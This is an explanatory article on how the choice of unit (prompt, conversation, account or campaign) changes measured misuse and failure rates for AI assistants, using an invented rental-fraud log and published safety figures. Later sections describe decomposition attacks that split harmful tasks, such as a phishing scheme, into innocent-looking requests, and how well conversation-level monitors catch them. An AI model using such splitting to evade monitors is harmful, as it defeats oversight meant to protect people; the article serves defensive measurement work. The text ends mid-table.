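# Choosing the unit of analysis for harm in AI assistant traffic: prompt, conversation, account or campaign

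## What records of assistant use contain and how they can be grouped

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude log the messages people send and the replies the system returns. Their safety staff use these logs to find misuse, count it and decide how to respond. To count misuse, they need a unit of analysis, which is what they count and judge as harmful or not. The unit can be a single message, a whole conversation, all activity on one account, or all activity that serves one criminal scheme, even across several accounts. Companies usually count failures per message or per reply, which works badly for harms in which no single message is harmful. The choice of unit also changes the failure rate.

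The log in this example is invented. Over five days, four accounts send 36 messages to an assistant in 14 conversations. A third of the lines look like this:

| Time | Account | Conversation | Request, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:12 | A | 1 | Write a listing for a holiday flat with a blue-tiled kitchen in Lisbon |
| Mon 09:40 | A | 2 | Shorten a listing for a holiday flat with a blue-tiled kitchen in Porto |
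| Mon 19:05 | A | 3 | Suggest a lemon cake without eggs |
| Tue 10:20 | B | 5 | Translate a reply to a guest: the owner is abroad, so no viewing |
| Tue 10:31 | B | 5 | Make the reply warmer |
| Tue 15:48 | B | 6 | Translate a similar reply to another guest |
| Wed 08:55 | D | 11 | Proofread an office lease |
| Wed 14:02 | C | 8 | Draft a polite reminder that a deposit is due |
| Wed 14:10 | C | 8 | Adapt the reminder for six more guests |
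| Thu 11:30 | D | 12 | Compare two quotes for cleaning a stairwell |
| Thu 16:45 | C | 10 | Set up a spreadsheet of guests, dates and deposits |
| Fri 09:15 | D | 14 | Apologise to two guests for a delay with the keys |

Each of these lines and each of the 14 conversations looks harmless on its own. The conversations start to look odd when grouped by account. Account A advertises what seems to be one flat in three cities, account B turns down every viewing, and account C collects deposits from seven guests for the same week. There could still be innocent explanations, since A could belong to a copywriter using a template, B to an owner who travels, and C to an agency with seven flats. These explanations fail when the accounts are read together, because the guests in C's reminders are also the guests in B's replies, which concern the addresses in A's listings. Seven parties are paying for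 the same week in one flat listed in Lisbon, Porto and Valencia, and account D is apologising to two of them for missing keys.

### What a provider records

The table leaves out most of what a real log holds. Besides prompts and uploaded files, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, the time and IP address of each request, the features used, and device identifiers. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists similar data, including names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, inputs and outputs.

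Business traffic often falls under separate terms. Software companies use the models through an API, which lets their own programs send requests. In its API documentation, OpenAI says its abuse monitoring logs for this traffic may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. These outputs come from a monitor, a separate system that reads traffic and flags or blocks suspected harm. A full version of the line for Tuesday at 10:20 would therefore link to a product, a payment card, a network address and some low monitor scores.

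Analysts can group records only as far back as the provider keeps them. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default. If the rental fraud ran through the API and a cheated guest complains after six weeks, the text has probably been deleted. Providers keep flagged material longer. Anthropic keeps a chat that its systems flag as a violation for up to two years, and the monitor's scores for up to seven years. Once the text is deleted, an analyst can still see that an account scored high but can no longer read the chat to find out why. The longer periods would not apply to the rental fraud, because no line in it scores high enough to be flagged.

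Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks show only across several interactions or accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for storing data long enough to correlate it, for the same reason. Both companies have responded with systems that let automated monitors look across records in storage the customer controls.

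### How the fields make up the units

A prompt is one message to the assistant and takes up one line in the log. A prompt and its reply form an exchange, also called a turn. A conversation is a series of exchanges that share one context, so the assistant can draw on earlier exchanges when it answers later ones. In a chat product, each conversation has its own number, so sorting the log by that number groups the exchanges by conversation. For agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as code and web browsers, the same unit is usually called a "session".

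Even this grouping can fail on an API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions. It can link requests for Claude Code, its coding agent, because it runs that product itself. For the API, its researchers instead sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a piece of code. They could read the history that came with each call but could not reconstruct the whole run. They also warn that such a sample over-represents long workflows. An agent that edits files two hundred times is two hundred times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that makes one call.

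An account is the login or API key under which the provider records traffic. One API key may serve a whole product with thousands of users, who can all look like a single customer to the provider. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that developers send a safety identifier with each request. This is a hashed (scrambled) username or email address that stays the same for each end user. The identifier is optional, and it does not carry over between APIs or sessions, so a developer who wants continuity has to send it again each time.

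The log has no field for the actor (the person or organisation behind one or more accounts) or for the campaign (all activity that serves one harmful objective, across any number of conversations and accounts). An investigator has to infer the actor from what accounts have in common, such as a payment card or a device. In the rental fraud, the evidence for the campaign is the guests' names and addresses that recur in the text from one account to the next.

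Record linkage means deciding which records belong to the same actor or campaign, and software can do part of it. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) retrieves earlier, related transcripts from other users' accounts and uses a language model to assess the suspicious ones together with the new request. A monitor that uses earlier records this way is called stateful.

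Each exchange belongs to one conversation, and each conversation usually belongs to one account. This nesting fails above the account level, because one person can hold several accounts and several people can share one. Suppose that in the example one person holds both A and B and pays for them with the same card, while a second person holds C. Account D belongs to a small property office where three employees share a login, and one of them is taking part in the fraud. Five people then use the four accounts, and three of them are committing fraud.

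The campaign also crosses account boundaries. It includes all of B and C, most of A (whose owner also uses it for baking) and one conversation in D, for a total of 28 of the 36 messages and 10 of the 14 conversations. Grouping by account would put the office lease with the apology about the keys. Grouping by person would separate them, if the provider could tell the three employees apart, but would still split the fraud into three groups.

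Whoever misuses an account may not be its holder. Anthropic mentions misuse carried out with credentials stolen from its business customers, where the account is in the victim's name.

### Four roles for a unit

A figure about misuse involves up to four units, and it is easy to assume that they are all the same one:

- The unit observed is what the monitor or reviewer has in view when judging.
- The unit judged harmful is what the verdict applies to.
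- The unit in the denominator is what makes up the total against which the provider counts failures.
- The unit acted upon is what the provider blocks, restricts or bans.

In the rental fraud, the units that the provider observes, judges, counts and acts on can all differ. Suppose the provider's monitor reads one exchange at a time. After a complaint, an investigator pieces the scheme together and concludes that the campaign is fraudulent. The provider's safety report counts failures per 100,000 conversations, and its remedy is to ban accounts.

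Each mismatch causes a problem. The monitor never raises an alarm, because the evidence is spread over more text than it reads. No conversation broke a rule on its own, so whoever compiles the report has to decide whether to count the fraud as ten harmful conversations, one or none. I would not call any of these counts wrong, but they give different rates. The ban on account D also shuts out two employees who did nothing wrong.

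Published documents mix units in the same way. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity scan messages. A fast classifier picks out those on either topic, and a second model judges the reply and can block it. OpenAI forecasts rule-breaking output per conversation turn, and expects about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns to violate the harassment policy. Under the heading "Actor Level Enforcement", the card describes measures that OpenAI calls a coarse tool. These apply to accounts, so an actor with three accounts would count as three.

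A judgment about one unit can also affect how another is handled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests when they come from accounts the company has assessed as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different answers because of earlier activity on their accounts. The company looks at even larger units in its threat investigations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes its stated focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

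### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of harmful units that a monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that it flags. The base rate is the share of all units that are harmful. The invented figures below are for a monitor that judges 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
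| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is 0.1%. This looks like a good monitor, yet only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, about one in twelve. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of correct flags is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

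The low base rate is the main reason so few of the monitor's flags are correct. If 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations were harmful and the monitor stayed the same, it would flag 900 harmful conversations and 990 harmless ones, so nearly half its flags would be correct. Moving from conversations to accounts or campaigns also changes the base rate, and usually the detection rate and false positive rate too.

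Recall also depends on the test cases. OpenAI reports that its two-stage monitor has an overall recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Recall is 87.7% and 74.9% on prompts alone, and 89.7% and 79.8% on the model's output alone. The test set combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from the company's investigators and synthetic examples. The percentages therefore measure performance on a deliberately difficult set of cases, not the share of all real misuse that the monitor catches.

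A monitor that checks one exchange at a time flags nothing in the rental fraud. If reviewers also label the 36 exchanges one by one, none is harmful, so the monitor is correct and recall is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. If they label the campaign as a whole, the monitor missed the one harmful item, and recall is 0%. Reviewers who already know about the fraud might instead label every exchange that served it as harmful, in which case the monitor missed all 28.

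## How the same failures give different rates per prompt, conversation and user

In the rental fraud, recall depended on how reviewers labelled the messages. Failure rates also depend on the unit, even when reviewers agree on which replies were failures. A conversation holds several replies and an account holds many more, so a larger unit has more chances to contain a failure. There are also fewer large units, so the number of units with a failure is divided by a smaller total.

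### From one prompt to many

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant fails on one prompt, for instance by giving a harmful answer. Its chance of getting through that prompt safely is 1 − *p*. Suppose that every prompt carries the same risk, and that a failure on one prompt makes failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through *n* prompts is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one failure is what remains:

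1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is OpenAI's forecast of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. If every conversation had ten turns, the formula would give about 86 violating conversations per 100,000. If every user took 50 turns a week, about 429 users per 100,000 would see at least one violation that week. The rate rises from about 0.009% per turn to 0.4% per user, even though the model behaves the same in all three cases.

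When *n* times *p* is far below 1, the formula gives almost exactly *np*, but this approximation becomes inaccurate as *np* approaches 1. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer, and mistakenly treat the chance of at least one harmful answer as roughly 1. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days would have more than one and over a third would have none. Nothing else in their paper depends on this mistake.

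Real traffic violates both assumptions. A request for a cake recipe carries less risk than a request about weapons, and replies within one conversation depend on each other because the assistant's input includes its own earlier answers. The expected number of failures still equals the number of prompts times their average risk, whether or not the failures cluster, but clustering changes how many conversations and accounts contain a failure.

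### One hundred failures in a million prompts

Suppose 10,000 accounts each send 100 prompts, in ten conversations of ten prompts each, and the assistant fails on 100 of the million prompts. Those failures could affect as many as 100 accounts, or as few as one if the assistant fails on every prompt that account sends.

| Unit counted | One failure in each of 100 accounts | 100 failures in one account |
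|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 100 of 1,000,000 (0.01%) | 100 of 1,000,000 (0.01%) |
| Conversation | 100 of 100,000 (0.1%) | 10 of 100,000 (0.01%) |
| Account | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 1 of 10,000 (0.01%) |

The per-prompt rate is the same in both columns, but the per-account rate differs by a factor of 100. The left column describes a rare fault in the model that any customer might run into. In the right column, one person may have found a request that produces the failure every time, or one person in trouble may be getting bad advice all week.

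The conversion formula predicts about 99.5 affected accounts, close to the left-hand column, because independent failures at this rate seldom hit the same account twice. A second formula covers both columns. If *m* is the average number of prompts per account and *k* is the average number of failures per affected account, then

share of accounts affected = *pm* / *k*.

This calculation only counts failures, so it doesn't assume they are independent. If *m* is 100, the rate is 1% when *k* is 1 and 0.01% when *k* is 100. An outsider who knows the traffic and both published rates can solve for *k* to find how concentrated the failures were. Companies rarely publish both rates for the same thing, but OpenAI did in October 2025 for signs of mental distress.

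### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and it had 800 million weekly users by October, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 22.5 messages per user per week.

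If every message had the same one-in-10,000 chance of showing these signs, the conversion formula would predict them in about 0.22% of users, or 1.8 million people. OpenAI estimates about 560,000, less than a third of that. The 1.8 million messages therefore come from fewer people, who send a little over three each on average.

The inputs to this inference are rounded and mismatched. The message total comes from July, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Dividing by that number gives nearly 26 messages each and predicts 0.26% of users, which makes the messages look more concentrated. Rounding matters more, since a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. Even the lowest value predicts 0.11% of users, still well above 0.07%. Heavy use by some people cannot explain the gap either. At one message in 10,000, someone would have to send thousands of messages a week before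 chance alone produced several with these signs, so the risk must differ between people, as one would expect with an illness.

OpenAI gives the same pair of figures for two other kinds of distress. The last two columns of this table follow from the traffic figures above.

| Signs of | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | Users predicted by independence | Messages per user counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
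| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.22% | 3.2 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.67% | 4.5 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7.5 |

The two published figures in the bottom row, which looks the most concentrated, measure different things. OpenAI counts messages that contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, but counts users only for explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Someone who hints at suicidal thoughts therefore adds to the message count but may not add to the user count. With a single definition, the last column would show fewer than 7.5 messages per user, but OpenAI's figures are not enough to calculate how many fewer. The row for emotional reliance is safer to use because OpenAI defines it the same way for messages and users.

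False alarms add some uncertainty. OpenAI notes that it has to tolerate some to find enough of the real cases. Random false alarms would usually fall on users with no other flagged messages and make the signs look more widely spread than they are. A novelist writing a disturbed character would set off many false alarms on one account, making the signs look more concentrated than they are.

User rates also depend on the length of the period. About 560,000 people a week could mean 560,000 over four weeks if they were the same people each week, or up to 2.2 million if they were all different. A message rate does not grow in this way over a longer period. Comparing a weekly user rate with a monthly one therefore requires knowing how many people appear in more than one week.

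There seem to be no newer figures of this kind. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a follow-up from May, reports test results but no new shares of users or messages. It explains that such counts are hard because an ordinary message can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. The user base has grown by half since the 2025 figures. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If the 2025 shares still held, 0.07% would now be 840,000 people and 0.15% would be 1.8 million.

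### Distressed users and failed replies

All of these figures count people in distress, not failures by the model, which may have answered every one of these people well. OpenAI says that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common across the three areas after an update, but it does not give the original rate, so readers cannot work out how often the model failed.

ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The figure comes from a test in which OpenAI's model scored 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad answers. OpenAI says error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million users would give 108,000 people, but this number is meaningless because the 9% comes from hard test cases and the 1.2 million from ordinary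 use.

Suppose instead that 1% of replies to the 1.8 million messages with signs of psychosis or mania were bad, or 18,000 a week. That rate is invented, but the denominator is now the right one. If the bad replies were independent of one another, they would reach nearly 18,000 people. If the model failed some people every time and others never, the same 18,000 replies would reach about 5,600 people. Those 5,600 would probably be in more danger than the 18,000, although the per-user rate is lower.

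The same uncertainty affects test results for long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 18% chance of at least one failure with the newer models and a 95% chance with the older one. If every reply failed in a few conversations and none failed in the rest, the chances would be 1% and 14%. The improvement is large either way, but a percentage of responses doesn't show how many conversations go wrong.

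### Repeated attempts

Tests of deliberate misuse raise the same question about attempts. The tester takes a set of tasks that an attacker might want the assistant to do and measures how often an attempt succeeds. An attacker can try again after a failure, so an average success rate of 5% per attempt can understate the risk.

If every task has a 5% chance of success on each try, ten tries give a 40% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. The same 5% average could also come from a set in which one task in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, and then ten tries are no more likely to succeed than one. The middle row of this table shows a set in which a fifth of the tasks succeed a quarter of the time and the others never do.

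| How the 5% arises | Tasks achieved after 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| A fifth of tasks succeed 25% of the time | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| One task in twenty always succeeds | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the share of tasks that succeed at least once over repeated attempts is highest when every task is equally likely to succeed. Any unevenness lowers that share, because further attempts add nothing on a task that has already succeeded. The conversion formula therefore gives an upper limit when the attempts on each task are independent. If a developer reports success only for single attempts, readers can't tell which row applies. Results at 10 and 100 attempts would narrow it down considerably.

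Measurements of this kind fall between the extremes. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five small open models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first took one "greedy" answer per query, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per query and had a separate model judge each one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with the greedy answer to 74% with 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

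If every query had a 0.3% risk, sampling each one 10,000 times would have produced at least one harmful answer to practically all of them, but Olmo-3-7B gave none on about 82%. The comparison is rough, because a greedy answer is not a random draw, but it suggests that risk is very uneven across queries, with a few failing easily, some failing once in thousands of tries, and many hardly ever failing.

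The ranking of models can also change. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per query, it gave harmful answers to more. Which model is safer depends on whether the assessment covers one person asking once or all traffic.

If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the expected number of harmful answers is one whether a single account makes the request 10,000 times or 10,000 accounts make it once each. The single persistent user has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. When the requests are spread across 10,000 accounts, each user has a 0.01% chance, and whoever receives the answer may have had no plan to persist. The per-prompt rate is the same in both cases, but a provider that looks at whole accounts could notice the persistent user.

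### How rewording changes the risk

Brute-force sampling takes too much computation when answers are very rare, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing that exact answer divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version produces an answer once in 10 tries and the original once in 100,000, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's risk of giving a harmful answer to that query.

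The estimates match brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot apply it to a closed model.

The researchers used the more efficient method to check how much a query's wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards. The risk often shifted by several orders of magnitude. On one question about spreading hostility towards foreigners, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% under the riskiest rewording. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from roughly one in eight million to 28%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from one in 5,000 to 45%.

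Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, and 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm a risk as low as one in a million. But when the researchers sampled directly from the riskiest rewordings, harmful answers did turn up sooner. The assumption of equal risk therefore fails even within a single question, since people who ask for the same thing in different words can face very different odds. A test with one wording per topic may miss most of the risk.

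The same conversion formula applies to queries as well as answers. Let *F* be the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold. The chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. If one query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, then a random batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their reworded queries and used it to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same questions on both sides. Real users will ask things that no test set contains. The study also covers only single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, so its rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

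### Volume times rate

The obvious way for a company with millions of users to estimate its total failures is to multiply the failure rate by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) builds a test around this calculation. The test borrows from reliability engineering, where engineers expose components to heat or high voltage to bring out faults sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts in 18 risk categories from an existing safety benchmark, AIR-BENCH 2024, and gave each one to four models repeatedly. At the most predictable setting, each model answered every prompt 100 times.

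The expected number of failures is then *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is the number of queries. This holds even if the answers are not independent, as long as *p* is right for the traffic in question, although Broadwater presents it as depending on independence. Independence affects how far the actual number may stray from the expected one, and Broadwater rightly warns that shared server conditions could make failures cluster.

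The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The table gives expected failures per 100,000 queries under three definitions for two of the models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

| Counted as failures | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and non-refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful answers, non-refusals and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

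Gemma looks eleven times worse than GPT-OSS under one definition and two and a half times worse under another, because the models fail in different ways. Gemma often omits a clear refusal, in about 14% of its answers, while GPT-OSS produces gibberish in about 6%. If a prompt has harmful intent, an answer passes only if it contains an explicit refusal, so steering the user towards a safe alternative without saying no counts as a failure. The first row is probably the better starting point for someone worried about harm, but someone who has to run a working product will also care about the gibberish.

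Broadwater argues that shallow tests conceal these differences. With three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they look nearly equal. The number of answers alone cannot explain this, because asking more often makes an average more precise but should not push it in one direction. The shallow test gives half credit for a non-refusal, and by that scoring Gemma's 100 answers per prompt would earn about 0.88. The gap from 0.978 is too large to be chance with 270 answers, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading. The deeper test is still useful for showing which prompts fail occasionally and which fail every time, since three answers cannot distinguish a prompt that fails 1% of the time from one that never fails.

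The larger problem with multiplying by volume is the choice of *p*. The 90 prompts come from a safety benchmark, so the forecast of 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries applies only to traffic made up entirely of such prompts. If one real query in 1,000 were of this kind and the rest were harmless, the forecast would drop to about 20 failures per 100,000 queries.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend this kind of correction after reviewing 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 166 rely mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. They would call this proportion an observed frequency rather than a probability, because it describes only the prompts in the test. To bring it closer to real use, they multiply the share of requests of a given type that the model does not refuse by how common that type is in real conversations.

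For self-harm, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests. Such requests made up 0.05% of a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the failure rate corrected for how common they are is about one per 100,000 queries. For hateful content, the model failed to refuse 4.9% of test requests, and such requests made up 0.14% of the collection, which gives about seven per 100,000. Hateful content therefore looks about six times as big a problem as self-harm after the correction, compared with about twice as big on the benchmark alone. The correction assumes that real requests are about as hard to handle as those in the test, and it leaves out how bad each failure would be. The result is still a rate per query, so to find out how many people receive these answers, a provider also needs to know the number of queries per person and how much failures cluster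 among the same people.

### What per-prompt rates are good for

Per-prompt rates remain the most practical measure for many purposes. They are cheap to produce. Broadwater puts the cost of testing a model on 225 prompts at about 6 cents with three answers per prompt, and 95 cents with 50. Testers don't need account records, so they don't have to decide which accounts belong to the same person or look through anyone's history. When a test turns up a bad answer, developers have the exact prompt and reply to work from.

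Per-prompt rates also allow fair comparisons between models, provided that the models are tested on the same prompts, under the same conditions and with the same grading. This makes the rates useful for regression tests, which developers repeat after each change to see whether anything has become worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model in this way, scoring each by the share of its answers free of content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance, but fell from 0.933 to 0.925 on extremism. A change that small may be noise, but developers can use it to decide where to look again without knowing how many users were affected.

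The 0.273 does not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI also built this test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The scores also do not show how many people received a bad answer in August.

Another problem with per-prompt rates from live traffic is that they fall when harmless traffic grows. Suppose the company with 100 failures in a million prompts adds a coding agent that sends another million requests, all harmless. The rate drops from 0.01% to 0.005%. The company could correctly report that failures per prompt had halved, although the same 100 failures still affect the same accounts. A fixed set of test prompts avoids this problem because its denominator does not change when customers use the product differently.

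## Harm that builds up within one conversation

Single-prompt tests miss any harm that takes several exchanges to form, because each exchange can pass review on its own. A user may steer the assistant step by step towards something it would refuse if asked outright. Harm can also build up without an attacker, when a person's delusion, dependence or despair deepens over a long conversation in which the assistant keeps going along with it.

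### Steering the assistant step by step

Attackers can use decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal none of them achieves alone. One of its examples is a phishing scheme, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. The user asks an AI agent to look up a company's staff portal, draft a security notice from the IT department and open an email account. The company's own IT staff might ask for all of this, so the purpose becomes clear only when the user has the agent send the notice, collect the replies and log in with the passwords.

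To stop this scheme at the start, a rule about single exchanges would have to forbid drafting security notices. The same problem arises when the attacker wants information. Each answer supplies facts for the next question, so the assistant's replies matter as much as the user's prompts. *THRD* (2026) proposes a defence against such attacks. It treats a partly helpful reply as a warning about where the conversation is heading, because such a reply is rarely a complete violation.

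*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reports that models of the time produced more harmful dialogues and longer final answers when researchers split a harmful question into more parts. The researchers grouped questions by their number of parts, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

More recent work has studied models' internal activity, which shows patterns that developers can use to detect harmful requests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that these patterns shift during a conversation and often fail to match those found with single prompts. They also become more distinct as the conversation goes on, so they can be detected, but a detector fitted to single prompts may miss them.

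### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the last message, the latest exchange, the whole conversation so far or a running summary of it. Reading only the last message takes the least computation but gives no context. The latest exchange includes the assistant's reply, so the monitor can tell a general answer from a detailed one. The whole conversation contains all the evidence, but rereading it takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 40 messages with 100 words each, a monitor that reads every message once reads 4,000 words. If it rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives, it reads 82,000. Running it only after the assistant's messages would cut that by about half.

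Pramod and colleagues compared several of these options on 582 harmful tasks that a user had split into parts, with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts, and one given the whole conversation caught 96%. The 78% is high for tasks in which no single request is supposed to look harmful, probably because the monitor was given the agent's messages and not the user's. In many transcripts, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the last one.

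A running summary costs less to read, but the summariser has to guess which details will matter later. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, had a small model summarise each conversation for two guard models (classifiers that label text safe or unsafe). The summaries hardly helped. Llama Guard missed 99.8% of harmful conversations when it read the full text and 99.0% when it read the summary, while Qwen Guard's misses rose from 79% to 82%. Selected quotations worked better for Pramod and colleagues. One of their monitors, which copies out the suspicious passages and then scores them, caught 93% of the split tasks. It saves no money, though, because the first step still has to read everything.

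### The sequential monitor

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* describes the best-known monitor for split tasks. The monitor evaluates each new request together with all the user's earlier ones. To test it, the researchers built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task also has a version split into harmless-looking parts. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 87% of the time on average.

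With a carefully written prompt, a small, cheap model used as the monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in random unrelated tasks. They concluded that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

Later tests support that conclusion only in part. Pramod and colleagues ran one of the original prompts on a newer model, which caught 94% of harmful split tasks and wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless ones. But they built these transcripts from DecomposedHarm's own tasks. Shen and colleagues instead used new conversations, in which an automated attacker adapted its questions to the answers it received. With GPT-5.2 as the monitor, the sequential method blocked 59% of harmful conversations in time and wrongly blocked 35% of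 harmless ones. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, it blocked only 17% of harmful conversations in time and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless ones.

The harmless conversations in this second test were harder to classify because they shared the technical vocabulary of the harmful ones. The monitor also never saw the assistant's replies. If two people ask the same five chemistry questions, and the assistant gives one general explanations and the other working details, only the second conversation is dangerous, but a monitor that reads only the questions has to treat both the same.

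### The reply that completes the harm

A monitor that reads the full conversation still has to decide when to step in. If it blocks the first question about a dangerous chemical, it turns away students. If it waits until the user's purpose is beyond doubt, the user may already have everything needed to cause harm. Shen and colleagues therefore define the target as the earliest reply that would make the conversation as a whole sufficient for harm. Their monitor, TurnGate, checks each reply before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it.

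Let *xₜ* be everything said before turn *t*, plus the user's new question and the assistant's undelivered reply. Let *g* be the harmful goal. Suff(*xₜ*, *g*) equals 1 if that material would be enough for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 otherwise. The target is

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*xₜ*, *g*) = 1.

If the conversation never becomes sufficient, *t*\* is infinite and the right decision is to block nothing. A block at *t*\* is timely, an earlier one cuts off a conversation that was not yet dangerous, and a later one comes after the assistant has given out the information. THRD evaluates a reply after the assistant has sent it and uses the result at the next turn, which is too late if that reply supplied the last piece of information needed.

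The researchers generated conversations with a known *t*\* by giving their automated attacker 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity and running it 20 times on each, for 8,000 conversations. After each reply, an evaluator checked whether the replies so far gave enough information to achieve the goal. The researchers also generated 8,000 harmless conversations from a matching set of harmless questions. They trained Qwen3-4B on the labelled turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward timely blocks and penalize early, late and false ones.

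The table shows results for conversations that grew out of goals and questions held back from training.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Blocked at *t*\* | Blocked too early | Blocked too late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
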